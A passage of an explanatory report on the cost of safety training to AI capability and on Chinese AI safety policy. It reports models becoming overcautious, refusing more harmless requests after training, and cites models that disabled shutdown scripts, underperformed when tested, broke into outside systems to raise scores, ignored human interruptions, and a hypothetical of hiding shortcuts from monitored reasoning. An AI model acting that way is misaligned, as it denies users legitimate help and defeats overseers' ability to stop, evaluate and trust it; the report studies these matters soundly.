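Ministral lost 5.05 points on GPQA-Diamond and 3.30 on MMLU-Pro. The selection rule checked neither test. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the first loss is ten answers and could be partly chance. But Zheng and colleagues also tried two other safety training methods on Ministral, and each lowered both scores by about three to five points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Ministral also started out as the least safe of the four models on the two standard safety tests, so it may have had the most to change.

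The loss was larger when the laboratory used ReSI to build its next model. In *Safin-1.5*, Zheng, Jin and colleagues (2026) first reworked Safin-1 to put its knowledge of biological and cyber hazards in removable parts, then applied ReSI. The success rate of one unseen attack method fell from 64 to 14 per cent, but compliance with harmless requests also fell, from 95.2 to 86.8 per cent. The model also lost 5.55 points on instruction following and 2.40 points on MMLU-Pro.

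The headline comparison in *Safin-1.5* makes the loss look smaller, at only 1.6 points, because it compares the finished model with the original Safin-1, which answered 88.4 per cent of harmless requests. The 8.4-point fall is a better measure of ReSI's effect, since it compares the model just before and just after that stage. Unnecessary refusals are a loss of capability because they leave the user's problem unsolved. The finished model failed to answer about 13 in every 100 harmless requests fully, while GPT-5.6-Luna answered them all.

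Another kind of safety comes from removing dangerous knowledge, and the removable parts allow an unusually clean measurement of how much general knowledge is lost with it. The researchers tested one model with and without those parts. Removing them cut its score on a test of hazardous biology from 82.8 to 40.8 per cent, and on hazardous cyber knowledge from 57.4 to 32.5 per cent, where guessing would give 25. General knowledge fell by 2.4 points, from 82.6 to 80.2 per cent.

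Researchers have disagreed for some time about how much safety alignment reduces capability. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) cites one paper with a title about safety alignment making reasoning models "less reasonable", and another with "breaking the safety-capability tradeoff" in its title.

Several groups now treat the tax as a real problem that needs a remedy. One remedy is null-space constrained policy optimisation, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a team based at Tsinghua, presents another, called orthogonal gradient projection. Both use a similar geometric idea. In a model with two adjustable numbers, suppose safety training would change the first by 3 and the second by 4, and general ability depends only on the first.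 A developer who changes only the second keeps the model's general ability and still gets part of the safety gain. Real models have billions of such numbers, and safety can be separated from general ability only approximately.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a remedy in which developers add artificial texts to the material a model first learns from, instead of relying only on later safety training. This had a marginal effect on general capabilities. The method also needs no new algorithm, which makes developers more likely to adopt it. Such remedies are useful only if safety training sometimes reduces capabilities, but if they work, they support Zeng's view that developers can avoid most of that loss.

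### What the tests leave out

Most of these experiments measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and even that result depends on which answers the researchers count as successful attacks. In ReSI, GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted. A 4 meant the answer contained explicitly prohibited content but did not fully give the user what they wanted, so the true rate of harmful answers may be higher than the attack success rate, both before and after training.

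The distinction between safety and capability is also unclear. Tong and colleagues used GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, to test whether a model is safe when people cannot easily check its work. Zheng and colleagues used part of the same set to measure reasoning ability. A model that got better at science could therefore look safer in one study and more capable in the other.

A model's refusals also reveal little about the goals it would pursue if it could act freely. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, GPT-5.2 gave no unsafe answers to questions about seeking power or resisting shutdown, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave unsafe answers to only 10 per cent of the questions about power. Yet both failed every time in a separate test of whether models obey a human who interrupts a long task, so a model's written answers about being stopped are evidently a poor guide to how it will act.

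The gap matters most for superintelligence. Zeng said in January that he expects training on human ratings to fail there, so he cannot rely on it just because it reduces capability only slightly in today's models. A method that doesn't reduce capability but stops working in more capable systems would not meet his prerequisite.

Researchers can also mistake a change in what a model reveals for a change in what it does. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as copying an answer instead of working it out. The model might take fewer shortcuts, or it might take just as many but leave them out of its reasoning. A researcher who counted only the shortcuts mentioned there would record a gain in safety either way.

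## Does Chinese policy treat safety as a prerequisite?

Chinese policy mostly does not treat safety as a prerequisite. Officials give development and safety equal weight, but in the same sentence they call development the first priority. They ask companies to guard against loss of control but do not require it. They do enforce one strict prerequisite, but it is largely political. A company cannot legally launch a model in China until it has met the regulator's standards, which list loyalty to the Party's values first.

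### Three rankings in one sentence

The official text most relevant to this question is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. TC260 released it on 14 September, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, guided the drafting, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The document opens its principles with a sentence that ranks safety and development three times. It gives the two equal weight (发展和安全并重), calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), and makes preventing safety risks the starting point and end goal of the work. Taken literally, development cannot be both equal to safety and ahead of it. A charitable reading might be that development is the state's goal for AI, while risk prevention is the purpose of a safety document. On either reading, nothing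 in the sentence makes safety a prerequisite for development.

The more detailed principles support the same conclusion. They call for regulators to be tolerant of AI research and to use "sandboxes", supervised trials that leave new products room for error. They also call for governance to run alongside the technology (随行伴跑), and give better support for innovation as a reason for controlling risk. Zeng's 2024 essay, in which safety serves healthy development, is consistent with these principles.

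The closest the principles come to a prerequisite is the "safety bottom line" (安全底线), which regulators must strictly defend. But the principles set no test for it, and while regulators are to take timely measures against dangers, developers don't have to prove safety beforehand. Suppose a lab wants to train a model that rewrites its own code, and nobody knows whether people could still control it. The rule that Yao and Zeng signed in 2023 would forbid the training because of that uncertainty, whereas these principles would allow it, perhaps in a sandbox, and the regulator would step in if a danger appeared.

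If Zeng's claim at Wuzhen is true, officials could put both goals first, which would remove the tension in the drafters' sentence. His January advice to slow down is much harder to reconcile with official language.

### From 2024 to 2026

Equal emphasis and the priority for innovation both appeared already in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), and two years of warnings have not changed them. The account of the danger, however, has changed. Version 1.0 gave loss of control a single sentence, at the end of a list of ethical risks, as something that might happen "in the future", and none of its four detailed principles mentioned it.

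Version 2.0, from September 2025, added a fifth principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new approach a "major leap" (China Daily, 2025). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the drafters also wanted people to keep the final decision at critical stages and proposed "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. The drafters warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about weapons. They also began to grade risks by a system's intelligence, its use and the scale of that use.

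Version 3.0 no longer treats loss of control as a future risk. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or broke into real outside systems to raise their scores. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control. The 2024 version called for timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and Version 3.0 adds threats to human survival. On catastrophic risks, however, its principles include only a promise to study rules that everyone could accept.

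Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described the new version of the framework as a benchmark that regulators may follow, though it is not mandatory. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen argued for a "dynamic" balance in which safety measures match the risks people find as they innovate. This position calls for safety in proportion to risk but does not make it a prerequisite for development.

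### Xi's steed and Xue's balance

China's president, Xi Jinping, made four points when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, official English text). The first was innovation, and he urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity". The second was that AI must be "secure and controllable" and always under human control. He did not make innovation or security a condition of the other. He compared AI to a fine steed that should gallop "with both speed and stability".

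The speech visibly influenced Framework 3.0, which refers to four questions that Xi had posed. The framework's principle on loss of control repeats, almost word for word, his list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

The fact that Xi put innovation first is weak evidence of his priorities, because the order varies between official lists. The government's guidelines for AI agents put safety and controllability first and innovation third (Chen and Gu, 2026, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*). Some officials have even described safety as a prerequisite. In 2019 a national expert committee issued principles stating that AI development should take social safety and respect for human rights as its precondition (前提). Xue Lan told Sanders that he and Zeng had worked together on the committee that drew up China's governance principles. At Davos in January 2025,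 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that a driver who cannot rely on the brakes cannot accelerate with confidence. That March, Chen Changsheng, who helped draft the government's annual work report, said AI should develop "under the premise of ensuring safety" (Concordia AI, 2025, *AI Safety in China #19*).

Ding's remark is the simplest version of the causal claim. In a January 2026 report, CAICT, a government think tank, makes the same claim about industry, arguing that growth will last only if companies build a "safety core" into it. So the idea is respectable in official circles. But a phrase such as "under the premise of" places no constraint on anyone until somebody checks whether the premise holds.

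Xue's account of how China regulates explains why nobody has to check for safety first. He described an attempt to balance innovation and safety, then told Sanders that regulators should act quickly and accept that their rules will have gaps they can fill later. He said government and companies should stop playing "cat and mouse" and look for risks together, and that officials should avoid heavy punishment unless there is clear danger to the public interest. In the transcript Pekingnology published, he conceded that governance is always catching up. This is a sensible way to handle correctable errors, but the argument for making safety a prerequisite is based on irreversible ones.

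### How much influence do the scientists have?

The fullest study of their influence is Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, which draws on dozens of interviews. It covers the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), whose leaders include Yao, Zeng and Xue. Singer and colleagues call its main backers "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea in official circles until the government takes it up. According to the study, these scientists and former officials made catastrophic risk a legitimate topic in China, but it still ranked below economic growth.

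CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions rather than a new agency. Its main job is to represent China abroad. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it did not test models itself when the study appeared, and it imposed no binding duties on developers. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mostly because it wanted a place in international discussions. Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts development first.

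They proposed judging CnAISDA's influence by whether the Shanghai conference in July 2025 produced concrete commitments. CnAISDA hosted a session there, with Yao among the speakers, and its members launched safety commitments for companies, including one on frontier risks. ITHome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reports that CAICT planned to follow up with disclosure and testing. The commitments were voluntary, so the test was partly met.

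Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* is more sceptical. It found that academic debates had limited influence on policy, and predicted that a new international body would replace CnAISDA as China's main voice on AI safety. That body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, now exists and is the body named in Framework 3.0's principle on international cooperation.

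The scientists' warnings and the official ones have grown more alike, but this doesn't prove that the scientists' warnings caused the official ones. Framework 3.0 supports its account of loss of control with reports of real incidents, which may have persuaded its drafters more than any joint statement did.

### Two readings of *anquan*

MIRI, an American research institute, takes the official language as a sign of real concern. Its July 2026 memo lists Chinese statements such as Xi's call to "forestall loss of control" and his 2024 agreement with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. It also quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, who said in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Several of these statements predate the incidents of 2026. But MIRI collected them to show that China is willing to cooperate,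 and its extracts from Xi's speech leave out his first point, on innovation. So although the memo is good evidence that Chinese leaders worry about extreme risks, it can't reliably show how they rank those risks against other priorities.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, warned in 2025 that the agreement may be partly a matter of wording, because *anquan* in official texts often means political security. His main evidence was a set of standards that the CAC released that March. The standards require developers to test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions and to update the bank at least once a month. They list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Ten of the 17 companies that had signed an earlier set of voluntary safety commitments helped write the standards. Colville also asked three approved Chinese chatbots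 to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two recommended none and praised the government's work instead.

Colville's reading cannot explain all of Framework 3.0. The framework describes a model that disables its own shutdown script much as a Western safety researcher would, and such a model is a danger to any government. MIRI's memo is a better guide to what officials fear. Colville's reading does fit the binding rules, and his article is a better guide to what officials enforce. Sheehan and Singer, who take Chinese concern about extreme risks seriously, agree that control of political content has been the main force behind those rules.

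### Duties, tests and money

On political content, then, China does treat safety as a prerequisite, since a model that fails the regulator's standards cannot legally launch, however useful it is. But the requirement applies at launch, so it does not address Zeng's greatest worry, which is that someone will build a superintelligence at all.

China has no comparable gate for loss of control. In March 2025 the national legislature promised only more research on a general AI law, which Concordia AI judged a distant prospect. The World Internet Conference (2026) describes TC260's ethics and safety guidelines of May 2026 as a "reference technical document". Such texts can become rules. Four months after Version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan for 24 standards, and some on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. The plan also proposed a guide to safeguards against loss of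 control, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it. Some binding rules are not political. Zeng told Sanders that ten ministries had jointly issued measures on human-like chatbots, partly to protect children.

China's regulator acknowledges that testing for technical dangers is incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at one of the CAC's technical centres, said in a September 2026 interview that China urgently needed regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of guardrails (CNR, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). Another official described a system that would combine companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. This system would come close to what the IDAIS signatories wanted if regulators made it compulsory before release and extended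 it to loss of control.

Open-source models show how far Chinese practice is from treating safety as a prerequisite. Framework 3.0 warns that users can strip the safeguards from such a model, and that its developer cannot repair every copy. A month earlier, Chen and Gu, writing in the state-run Global Times, celebrated the open release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as a sign of national strength. A strict prerequisite would require developers to deal with both dangers before release, because nobody can recall the model afterwards.

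Spending on safety is harder to judge. Xi's new pledges in July were for training places, centres for applying AI, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries; none were for AI safety research. Zhang Hongjiang, an investor who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, warned in September that investment in keeping AI under control was far from adequate worldwide, not only in China, according to Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026). He wanted developers to put more effort into testing models than into extending their abilities, and pointed out that most research money for nuclear power stations now goes to safety. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that his own academy has not been a major producer of safety research.

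### Other Chinese views, and foreign ones

Unlike Zeng, Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, sees a conflict between safety and capability. He argues that intelligent machines need some freedom, so people cannot expect them to obey completely. If he is right, at least one kind of safety will limit capability however the machines are trained. Huang Tiejun, who has chaired the Beijing Academy, signed the 2023 pause letter, as Zeng did, but later said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, meaning that defences should develop faster while capability keeps growing. Zhou Bowen, who heads Shanghai AI Laboratory, promotes its AI-45° Law.

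Chinese experts rarely contradict settled Party policy in public, but Logogram observes that they have considerable freedom where the leadership has not decided. Their open disagreement suggests that the leadership has not settled this question.

The prerequisite framing is not especially Chinese. Western scientists also signed the 2023 IDAIS statement, and Russell, who is British, put its demand more bluntly than any Chinese official has. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, more than 60 signatories, including China, the European Union, India and Japan, endorsed a statement that treated safety and trust as conditions for getting the most from AI, though most of the statement promoted development. The United States and Britain did not sign it.
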